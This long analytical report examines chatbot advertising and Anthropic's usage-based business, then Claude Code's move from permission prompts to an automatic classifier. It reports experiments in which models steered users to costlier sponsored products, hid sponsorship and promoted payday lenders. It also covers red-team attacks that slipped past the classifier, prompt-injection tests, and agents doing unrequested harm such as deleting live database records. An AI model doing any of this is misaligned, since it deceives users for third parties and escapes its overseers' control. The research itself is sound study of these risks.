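OpenAI started with large advertisers, who had to commit at least $200,000, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI builds ads sales org while merchant feed role stays unfilled*. On 5 May it dropped the minimum, let any American business buy ads through a self-service tool, and began charging per click as well as per view. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to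 26 More Countries* reports that by October more than 100,000 advertisers were using the system and people in 83 countries could see the ads. In early November Infobae's *OpenAI sumó a Magnite y PubMatic para vender los anuncios de ChatGPT* (2026) reported that two companies that auction advertising space on websites would sell the slots OpenAI could not fill itself.

ChatGPT has room for much more advertising. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* reports that fewer than half of the users who could see ads saw any, 43.4% in the United States. It also reports doubts about whether the ads earn advertisers enough to justify the price.

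In October OpenAI's engineers explained how the company chooses an ad. One language model writes the answers, and another, called the orchestrator, reads the conversation and writes search queries for products that might suit the user. If the user has allowed personalization, the orchestrator also uses past conversations that OpenAI does not class as sensitive. The system retrieves matching ads, scores them and enters the best in an auction. It may show no ad, which the engineers called "an ordinary, successful outcome", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, but never see the queries.

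Asad Awan, who leads the advertising product, described its auction in AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*. The auction works much like a second-price auction, in which the winner pays roughly what the next bidder offered and so gains little by bidding less than the ad is worth. An advertiser can lose to a lower bidder whose product suits the user better.

OpenAI has kept ads separate from answers in this design, but it has loosened other limits on them. In January Simo described ads that related to the current conversation, but Awan gave the example of a user who once mentioned hiking shoes and later sees a discount on them while asking how to revise a work email. Since November ChatGPT has also shown ads while people wait for it to generate an image, and Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026) quotes a user who saw a pet food ad unrelated to his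 conversation. Simo had ruled out ads near mental health topics, but OpenAI now trains models to distinguish people discussing their own mental health, who see no ads, from people learning about mental illness in general, who may see them.

OpenAI had said from the start that it would expand advertising as its safeguards matured. These changes came in the first ten months, and a new business was bound to experiment. None of them breaks OpenAI's promise to keep advertisers out of ChatGPT's answers. But they are what Anthropic predicted, and more will follow, since OpenAI has said it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with ChatGPT's users.

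The evidence on engagement is thinner. Awan told AdExchanger that OpenAI does not use ads to keep people on ChatGPT longer. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay per click or per outcome, such as a purchase, so an extra hour of idle conversation earns OpenAI nothing by itself. But each new conversation is another chance to show an ad. Digiday cites a forecast by the analyst firm New Street Research that ChatGPT's commercial chats will grow from 45.9 billion in 2026 to nearly 380 billion in 2030, while the share of all chats that carry ads rises from 20% to 28%. If commercial chats are the ones that carry ads, the total number of chats would have to grow about sixfold. Most of the growth in advertising would then have to come from more people using ChatGPT or from people using it more often.

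### What experiments have measured

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a commercial instruction changes a chatbot's advice. They had 23 models act as a travel company's booking assistant, with a system prompt that suggested, but did not require, favouring airlines that paid the company a commission. A simulated customer then asked for a flight, and the model had to recommend either a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

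Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half of the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended this flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Claude recommended it least often of these four models, but in another test it failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98% of its sponsored recommendations, compared with 89% for GPT-5.1.

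Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these experiments on ten openly available models and two from OpenAI. They confirmed the general result but found that the percentages could change a lot. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, compared with about 71% in the original study. They think OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime. A fault in their first attempt also produced a rate of 4.7%, where the original results implied about 65%.

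Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence against sponsored recommendations. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate of these recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the ten open models and from 53% to zero in the OpenAI models. In another test, a user described financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans. Both OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials. The researchers counted these cases by searching for the lenders' names and similar phrases, a method they estimate overcounts by less than 2%.

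A travel company that rents a model through an API can run an assistant of this kind, and Anthropic's promise covers only what its own users see. The experiment shows that a company building on Claude could use a few words in the system prompt to get it to promote sponsors to the public at least some of the time.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people follow such advice. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. They had secretly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored" and promoted them in five ways.

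| How the researchers promoted the sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
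| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Showing the sponsored books first in the chat had little effect, and the difference from the search engine was not statistically significant. Telling the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the rate at which participants picked sponsored books. Warnings and labels reduced that rate slightly, but the reduction could be chance. Persuaded participants turned down a $1 bonus to keep their books about as often as other participants did, so they did not seem to value the books less.

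ChatGPT's ads appear in labelled boxes below the answer, which is closer to the neutral placement than to persuasion, so this experiment gives some support to OpenAI's claim that separation protects users. It also indicates how much revenue OpenAI may give up by keeping ads separate. Advertisers who pay per purchase would pay more for a chatbot that sold twice as many books, and OpenAI already charges most advertisers by results, so it would gain from allowing persuasion. Anthropic's prediction about expanding incentives is most plausible here, although OpenAI has not taken that step.

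The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers found no significant differences in persuasion between them. Anthropic's sales to businesses had not made Claude noticeably resistant to this instruction.

Users are also poorly placed to notice if a company breaks its promise. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 179 people used a chatbot that either had no ads or put personalized ads inside its answers, with or without a label. About half of those who saw labelled ads did not notice any. Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, and trusted the chatbot less when the ads were labelled. As with flattery, people may prefer answers that serve them worse, so a company would not necessarily lose users by hiding ads in its answers. In March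 OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from its ads, without publishing the figures, but surveys of trust would miss any influence that users had not noticed.

These researchers all built their own chatbots or simulations, and none tested ChatGPT with its real ads. They also didn't measure whether people spend more time with a chatbot that earns money from advertising, which was Hitzig's main concern. Researchers would need OpenAI's usage data from before and after February 2026 to measure that.

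### Whether this is a reason to sell to businesses

Companies can also avoid advertising by selling consumer subscriptions, so Anthropic's post supports refusing ads more directly than it supports selling to businesses. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus and Pro see no ads, and Anthropic listed both paid subscriptions and enterprise contracts as the income that keeps Claude ad-free.

Business customers matter more for people who pay nothing, because a company has to fund their use from other revenue. Anthropic can cover the cost of its free version with revenue from companies that pay for Claude at work. OpenAI has a much larger free service to support, with more than a billion weekly users by August. Its argument about access has merit, because a chatbot available only to subscribers would exclude many of those users.

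So far, advertising pays for little of this. In August, ads were bringing in less than a dollar a year per weekly user. In total, they made up about a fiftieth of OpenAI's revenue, which Dir.bg put at about $50 billion a year at October's rate. OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. The case for access depends on what ads will earn later. ContentGrip's *OpenAI builds scaled ads team around reseller growth*, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI's targets were $2.5 billion for 2026 and $100 billion a year by 2030.

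OpenAI's example also shows that earning revenue from businesses does not stop a company from selling advertising. Greg Brockman, its president, said in the autumn that business customers now supply most of the company's income, Dir.bg reports, yet in the same months OpenAI was expanding its advertising to more countries and advertisers and adding new kinds of ad. A company with a huge free audience can earn money from advertisers whatever else it sells. Anthropic has a smaller consumer audience, so it gave up less potential revenue by promising not to sell advertising, but it would give up more if that audience grew.

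Anthropic has kept its promise so far. Its prospectus shows income from metered use and subscriptions and none from ads, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). But the company did not promise to avoid ads forever. It wrote that it would be open about its reasons if it needed to revisit its approach, and it mentioned cheaper subscriptions and regional prices as other ways to reach people who cannot afford the current ones. Altman had called ads a "last resort", but OpenAI began selling them once it needed the income, and Anthropic's owners may one day face a similar choice.

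### Purchases through Claude

Anthropic does want Claude to help people buy things, and said in the same post that it was particularly interested in agentic commerce, in which Claude handles a purchase or booking for the user from start to finish. It distinguished transactions by who begins them. A user may ask Claude to find running shoes or compare mortgage rates, but an advertiser may not pay to have Claude show users its product.

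This rule keeps out unwanted promotion but does not cover how Anthropic would earn money from purchases. The Decoder notes that Anthropic could earn money from them, much as OpenAI plans to, and Anthropic did not say in its post whether it would charge shops. In the flight experiment, too, customers started the conversation, and the conflict of interest came from the commission that some airlines paid. If shops paid Anthropic a share of each sale, it would earn more from some recommendations than from others, even when the user had asked for help and no advertiser was involved.

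## Anthropic's prospectus and the incentive to sell more usage

Anthropic earns nothing from advertising, but most of its income rises with use. It had to explain this to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, just over three weeks before its shares began trading. Anthropic calls its metered billing "pay-for-intelligence", and Financial Express (2026) quotes its forecast that this will remain "the substantial majority of total revenue for the foreseeable future".

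### Metered billing and subscriptions

Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from metered billing in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of its revenue, and the other $6.9 billion from subscriptions, according to the research firm Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic* (2026). Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model for complex work, costs $4 for every million tokens it reads and $20 for every million it writes. A short question that takes 1,000 tokens to read and 500 to answer therefore brings in about 1.4 cents. An agent that reads 500,000 tokens of a company's code and writes 50,000 brings in $3 before discounts, more than 200 times as much. One company with a few busy agents can bring in more revenue than thousands of people asking questions.

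Anthropic can earn more from subscribers who use its models more. The Pro plan costs an individual $20 a month, and Max, which allows more use, costs $100 or $200. Someone who keeps reaching the limit can pay for extra use or move to a more expensive plan. The Enterprise plan, for larger organizations, charges a fee for each employee and bills separately for the amount they use. Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, told Morningstar before the filing that he expected Anthropic to drop subscriptions.

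The filing also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that a group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spends about $900, even after counting those who cut back or left (The Indian Express, 2026). Anthropic divides revenue from the group in the latest three months by revenue from the same group in the same three months of the previous year, according to the definition quoted in *Anthropic's S-1* (OnlyCFO, 2026). The group includes every customer that paid at least $1 in the earlier period, except Pro and Max subscribers, because their fixed fees do not rise and fall with use.

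Before Anthropic published the figure, analysts at PitchBook (2026) had estimated 140%, or 170% at most. OnlyCFO calls 900% abnormal and warns that an average can hide what most customers do. Suppose ten customers each spent $10 last year. If nine doubled their spending and the tenth increased its spending to $720, the group's total would rise from $100 to $900, even though the typical customer had only doubled its spending.

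Even so, this measure covers a large part of Anthropic's growth. The company's revenue was about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and almost $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026. If customers in the group had provided all of the earlier revenue, a ninefold increase would have brought it to about $12.5 billion, roughly three quarters of the later total. The true share is lower because the group excludes Pro and Max subscribers.

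Net revenue retention could influence Anthropic's managers much as return rates influenced OpenAI's in April 2025, and it is similarly ambiguous. A customer's spending rises whether Claude does more useful work or uses more tokens to do the same work.

### What an extra hour of use is worth

In a hypothetical example, an extra hour of use costs the seller $0.50 in computing and brings in $0.60 if advertisers pay for it, nothing if the user pays a flat monthly fee, and $1.00 if the customer pays by the token.

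| How the seller earns money | Income from the extra hour | Cost of computing | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $0.60 | $0.50 | +$0.10 |
| Flat monthly fee | $0.00 | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Metered billing | $1.00 | $0.50 | +$0.50 |

The flat fee gives the seller the least reason to want more use, since the subscription seller loses money on the extra hour. Sellers that charge by usage or run advertising both gain from it, and which gains more depends on the advertising price. A cost of half the price is plausible for Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that the company's spending on computing came to 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, though that total includes training new models as well as running existing ones.

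People who use a subscription heavily may also be more likely to renew it, which weakens the case for flat fees. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and uses the model for 20 hours, which costs the seller $10. If there is a 90% chance each month that she renews, she stays for ten months on average, and the seller earns $100 from her. Now suppose she uses it for one more hour a month, which cuts the monthly profit to $9.50 but raises the chance of renewal to 91%. She stays for about eleven months on average, and the seller earns about $106. In this example, the extra hour increases the seller's profit if it raises the renewal rate by more than half a percentage point.

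A subscription seller can therefore profit from encouraging a habit, but only if the extra use causes people to renew. If people who find the model useful simply tend both to use it more and to renew, persuading them to stay longer gains the seller nothing. The seller also loses money on subscribers who use the model for more than 40 hours a month, whereas advertising and metered billing have no such limit on profitable use.

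The cost of an extra hour of use also depends on the supply of computing power. When a company has idle machines that it must pay for anyway, another hour costs it almost nothing, so any extra use that brings in money is worth having. When it is short of machines, an hour spent serving a subscriber may displace one that a metered customer would have paid for, which gives the company good reason to limit subscribers' use. Anthropic seems to have been short in the third quarter of 2026, when, according to Sacra, it blamed its lower profit margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

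Advertising and metered billing both reward volume, but advertising needs people to look at a screen, whereas an agent can use tokens all night while everyone is asleep. For a service that runs customers' agents, Anthropic charges $0.08 for each hour an agent is active, on top of the charge for tokens. A seller can earn money from this usage without flattering or distracting anyone. Metered billing gives the seller a reason to want agents that work longer on larger jobs, and it could also reward waste, such as needlessly long answers or default settings that choose an expensive model for easy work.

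### Customers who watch their bills

Amodei's supporters can reply that business buyers, unlike users of a free chatbot, see the bill and can switch to another provider. In mid-2026, many business buyers were unhappy with how much they were paying.

When Anthropic filed draft paperwork for its share sale, Sam Altman told CNBC that companies' worries about cost were "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reports his remark and a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were realizing how much they spent on Claude. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organizations had already cut back, and advises buyers to resist long contracts.

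Axios also repeats a consultant's story about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. The story is second-hand and the sum is hard to believe, since Anthropic's revenue averaged less than $4 billion a month even in the second quarter of 2026. But smaller accidents are plausible, because the employee who starts an agent usually doesn't pay for it, and the person who pays may not learn the cost until weeks later. The bill also doesn't show how many of the tokens were needed for the work.

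Anthropic's customers can switch to other models. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many have no long-term contract and can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. Sacra reports that companies often use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and move work between them as new releases change which is better at a given task. Customers can also use cheaper models that anyone can download and run. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that such models handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the money spent there. Developers on Vercel seem to be sending routine work to cheap models and paying Anthropic for the rest.

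Anthropic's growth gives some indication of how readily customers will switch providers. Its revenue rose by 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 47% from the second to the third. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, and mentions claims that companies use less AI in the summer. Price cuts explain little of it. Anthropic estimated that they reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and without them growth would still have been only about 52%. If thezvi is right, buyers responded more to the models' quality than to their price. Total spending on Claude kept growing, so the backlash at most slowed Anthropic's sales growth.

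Anthropic's prospectus contains the best evidence that buyers restrain a seller that charges by usage. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes its statement that Opus 5.5 "reduced customer costs per task by approximately 40%" compared with Opus 5, the previous version. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20% in September, the month it released Opus 5.5. If that was the whole price difference between the two models, Opus 5.5 must also use about 25% fewer tokens per task, since 80% of the price times 75% of the tokens is 60% of the cost. A company trying to inflate its customers' bills would not do this. The 40% is Anthropic's own figure, in a document meant to attract investors, but customers can check it against their invoices.

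Competition gave Anthropic a strong reason to cut costs. OpenAI had cut prices fivefold in July, and the Chinese company Moonshot was selling a model at half the price of Opus 5.5.

Cheaper tasks don't remove the incentive to sell volume. If each task costs 40% less, Anthropic must sell two thirds more tasks to earn the same revenue. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks this is achievable across the industry, and argues that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if use keeps growing at its current pace. Competition therefore discourages sellers from wasting tokens on a task, but it also means they need customers to give them many more tasks, including some that people do now.

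Anthropic has plenty of room to sell more usage outside programming. Rijo reports that Enterprise users who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. In September Anthropic began merging its chat application with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that reads files and operates other software. It told investors that people can now move from a simple question to a long task in the same conversation. This is convenient for users, and the longer tasks also raise the bill for organizations on the Enterprise plan.

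### Pressure to keep total use growing

Anthropic has taken on costs that only much greater usage can cover. As of its amended filing of 2 November, it had committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of them for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. These figures come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic can cancel some of its agreements, but it must pay for much of the capacity whether or not customers use it, while many customers can stop paying quickly. Once the new capacity arrives, Anthropic will lose money on each unused machine, and the obvious way to avoid that will be to sell more usage.

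Advertising-funded companies also build data centres in advance, so this pressure isn't specific to selling to businesses. But selling mainly to businesses leaves Anthropic with fewer ways to respond. Unlike Google or Meta, it has no other large business to absorb a fall in demand for its models.

Investors add to the pressure. Yeni Şafak reports that the company's expected value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion by the time of the filing, as growth slowed. The shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, above the offer price of $83. Buyers at that price were counting on continued growth, most of which has to come from increased usage.

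Public shareholders can't force Anthropic to grow faster, however, because the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects most of the board. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company tells buyers that the law requires it to balance their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. On the first day of trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that new models are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Even with these protections, the company still has to pay for its computing.

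Metered billing also brings in money from customers who break Anthropic's rules. In the prospectus, the company estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies or commercial terms. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic continues to earn money from such customers while it investigates them, so stricter enforcement could reduce its income. An advertising company has the same conflict when abusive users see its ads, but under metered billing the heaviest abusers are among the most valuable customers.

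OnlyCFO thinks most of this money came from companies using Claude's answers to train competing models, a practice called distillation. If so, Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop them as well as a principled one, because every answer it sells them strengthens a rival. It would have less commercial reason to act against a customer whose misuse harmed only strangers. Anthropic expects the share to fall as its enforcement improves. Whether it does will be a useful test, because success would mean losing a source of revenue it has already reported to shareholders.

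### Individual users as a route to corporate sales

Anthropic wants individual users too. Its prospectus calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine". In marketing, a funnel is the path from the many people who try a product to the fewer who end up paying for it, or paying much more. Anthropic told investors that people who find Claude useful for themselves recommend it at work, their colleagues take it up, and eventually the employer buys it for the whole organization.

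The New Republic notes that the workplace software companies Dropbox, Slack and Zoom described their free versions in much the same way when they went public. Anthropic hired Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, as chief product officer in 2024, which may have been an early sign of the plan.

Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic wrote that the effects of regular use on "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior" are "not yet fully understood". It added that risks to children may be especially acute, and that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after releasing it. The New Republic's writer, who works at a centre for business and human rights at New York University, objects to these disclosures and concludes that Anthropic is using ordinary consumers both to win corporate customers and as test subjects in a public health experiment.

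Any company that offers a chatbot to the public before anyone knows its long-term effects is running the same experiment as Anthropic, and OpenAI is running it with more than a billion people. American law also encourages companies to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so admitting uncertainty there isn't evidence of harm. The New Republic leaves open whether the warnings are candid or routine. It also credits Anthropic with good results in a March 2026 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which Claude was one of two chatbots out of ten that consistently refused to help users plan violent attacks.

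The criticism does establish that Anthropic has a commercial reason to attract consumers, even though its business model was supposed to let it do without them. It may not need their money, but it wants some of them to like Claude enough to persuade their employers to buy it.

How much Anthropic depends on consumers is uncertain. Subscriptions made up 21% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that includes plans for companies, so Anthropic would keep at least 79% of its revenue if every Pro and Max subscriber left. In Sacra's breakdown by customer size, about 11,900 customers that each paid at least $100,000 in the year to September supplied 74% of revenue. The rest came from some 40 million smaller customers, who paid about $230 each on average. That is close to the price of a Pro subscription for a year, which suggests that many of them are individuals.

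Anthropic also has a much smaller consumer audience than its rivals. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4% of US internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini. Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform".

If the prospectus is right that individual users lead their companies to adopt Claude, direct payments understate the importance of consumers. Anthropic says it has seen this "consistently", but it has an interest in telling investors that a cheap product for individuals leads to large contracts. The share of its corporate accounts that began with one enthusiastic employee would show how much the consumer product matters. Anthropic also reached businesses through the large cloud companies' online marketplaces, where employers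 already buy their computing. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through them.

How Anthropic depends on individual subscribers matters as well as how much. It has little to gain from keeping a Pro subscriber in conversation all evening, since each hour costs it money and doesn't make her a more useful advocate. It does gain if she is impressed enough to recommend Claude to her employer. Flattery can help, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated agreeable answers as better and trusted the model more. Her employer will then judge Claude on its work and may find faults that she missed, but she may never recommend a model that tells her that her plan is flawed.

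## Coding agents that work with less supervision

Critics say that business customers want agents that work without a person checking each step, and metered billing gives Anthropic a reason to provide them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, allows a fairly direct test of this criticism because the company has published detailed figures on how people supervise it.

### How Claude Code works and what it earns

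A developer gives Claude Code a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a fault in a login page. The model works by writing requests to use tools, for example to read a file, edit one or run a command. A program on her computer carries out each request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. If a test fails, the model can change the code and run the test again. It continues until it has changes for her to review.

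At a permission prompt, the program pauses this loop, shows the developer the requested command, and runs it only if she agrees. This check matters because a command can do nearly anything she could do on that computer, including deleting a database or uploading private files. Under its original settings, Claude Code asked before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic considered this a safe default, but conceded that users "can't kick off a large task and walk away".

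Claude Code started as a side project at Anthropic. Ghaffary's *Surprise coding breakthrough that made Anthropic into an AI juggernaut* reports that so many of the company's engineers started using it that Dario Amodei asked its creator, Boris Cherny, whether he was forcing them to. Programming assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor were already popular, but Claude Code was meant to work more independently. Anthropic released a preview in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with its own coding agent, Codex, in April. So within about two months, AI companies were competing over how much an agent could do alone.

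The best figure for Claude Code's revenue dates from February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) put its run rate at more than $2.5 billion and said that over half of this came from enterprise use. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) gives Anthropic's total run rate at the time as $14 billion, so Claude Code supplied about 18%. That share may have changed a great deal since then, because Sacra estimates that the company's run rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, who in his Morningstar interview called Claude Code the biggest cause of Anthropic's growth, was still citing the February figure.

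The 18% also excludes coding tools that other companies build on Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes much of the growth in the first half of 2026 to businesses using Claude for programming and office work.

### Why a business gains from not watching

Suppose a developer works eight hours a day and an agent needs an hour for each task. If she has to supervise it the whole time, answering prompts, she finishes eight tasks. If she spends only 30 minutes on each, writing instructions and checking the result, she can run several agents at once and finish 16. At 15 minutes per task, she finishes 32. Cutting her time per task from 60 minutes to 30 adds eight tasks a day, and cutting it by only another 15 minutes adds 16 more. The last minutes of supervision are therefore the most valuable to remove, and they are likely to be the minutes she spends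 checking the work.

If Anthropic charges $3 per task, the developer's employer pays $24 a day when she watches every step and $96 when she spends 15 minutes on each task.

Customers want agents that need less supervision. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight and has engineers review their work in the morning. InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) reports that Sid Chaudhary, head of product at the software company Intempt, was pleased that a user can "actually walk away". But an unwatched agent that takes a company's website down for a day may cost more than it saved in a month, so a sensible employer wants less supervision only up to a point.

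### How long Claude Code runs alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions and measures the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Only one turn in a thousand lasted that long, so the figure describes the most ambitious users.

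The researchers also found that newer users let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. The researchers concluded that experienced users still supervised Claude, but by stepping in when something went wrong instead of approving each step. That is reassuring when users are present, but nobody may be there to interrupt an agent that runs overnight.

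Turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a better model. The researchers took this as a sign that growing trust and more ambitious tasks explained part of the increase, and that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. They also cited an estimate by METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But few employers would leave an agent alone with work it fails half the time, and the researchers acknowledged that METR's estimate and turn length were not directly comparable. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in finding that customers give agents too little freedom.

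Anthropic can see less of what happens in agents that other companies build on its API. The researchers had Claude examine nearly a million actions by these agents, and it judged that 73% involved a person in some way and only 0.8% were irreversible. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, although the researchers could not see every check that customers had built into their own systems.

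### From asking permission to an automatic check

By June 2026 many users had stopped reading Claude Code's permission prompts or had switched them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules allowing some commands to run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

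Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second AI system, called a classifier, checks each action before it runs. The classifier blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

| Date | Permission settings |
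|---|---|
| Before March 2026 | By default, users approve every file change and command, though they can switch the checks off |
| March 2026 | Anthropic offers auto mode as a preview on the Team plan, where an administrator must approve it first |
| 14 August 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and stays optional for Enterprise and API customers |
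| Late October 2026 | Anthropic extends the default to most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team, and promises Enterprise administrators notice before it changes theirs |

Anthropic was open about auto mode's commercial appeal. It wrote that auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks running for hours, and that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it completed about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Early adopters were probably keen users already, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference.

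The order of the changes doesn't fit the idea that large business customers drove Anthropic to loosen its controls. Individuals on Pro and Max got the new default along with small companies, ahead of the largest customers, who pay by the token and would bring in the most extra revenue. Anthropic had planned to switch Enterprise customers within about a month of the August announcement. It gave their administrators time to review the change first, which it didn't do for individual subscribers.

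### Whether the automatic check is safer

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

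Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers caught only six that auto mode let through. Adding human review to auto mode would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Longer runs give an agent more chances to make mistakes, but auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands and the testers let through 86%. An agent using auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before as many got through as with human review alone.

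The testers worked in a test environment, with nothing of their own at risk. Developers protecting their employer's systems might check commands more carefully, although the 97% approval rate suggests that many don't. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands they approve are harmless.

Anthropic compared auto mode with approval prompts that many people no longer read, which is an easy standard to beat. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual prompts, so they evidently do exercise judgement when a question is worth their attention. Asking them less often, and only about decisions that matter, might protect them better than either arrangement in the study, but a business would still need someone available to answer at times when it would rather have them doing something else.

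Apollo Research, a British company that studies AI safety, also found weaknesses in the classifier. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the rate fell to 7% on a set that included attacks Anthropic had never seen. Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the classifier, which would probably miss a smaller share of ordinary errors.

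Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, compared with 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's similar mode. But auto mode added little protection in this test, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same Claude models with their permission checks switched off.

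The published data all concern Claude Code, but in October Anthropic made auto mode the default in most of its other apps, whose users often aren't programmers. Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, hides the underlying code, according to the prospectus passages quoted by Rijo. An accountant who can't judge a technical command gains little from being asked to approve it, so the automatic check may help her more than it helps a programmer. But she may also be slower to notice when the check lets through something it should have blocked.

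### Accidents in customers' systems

Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting records from a live database.

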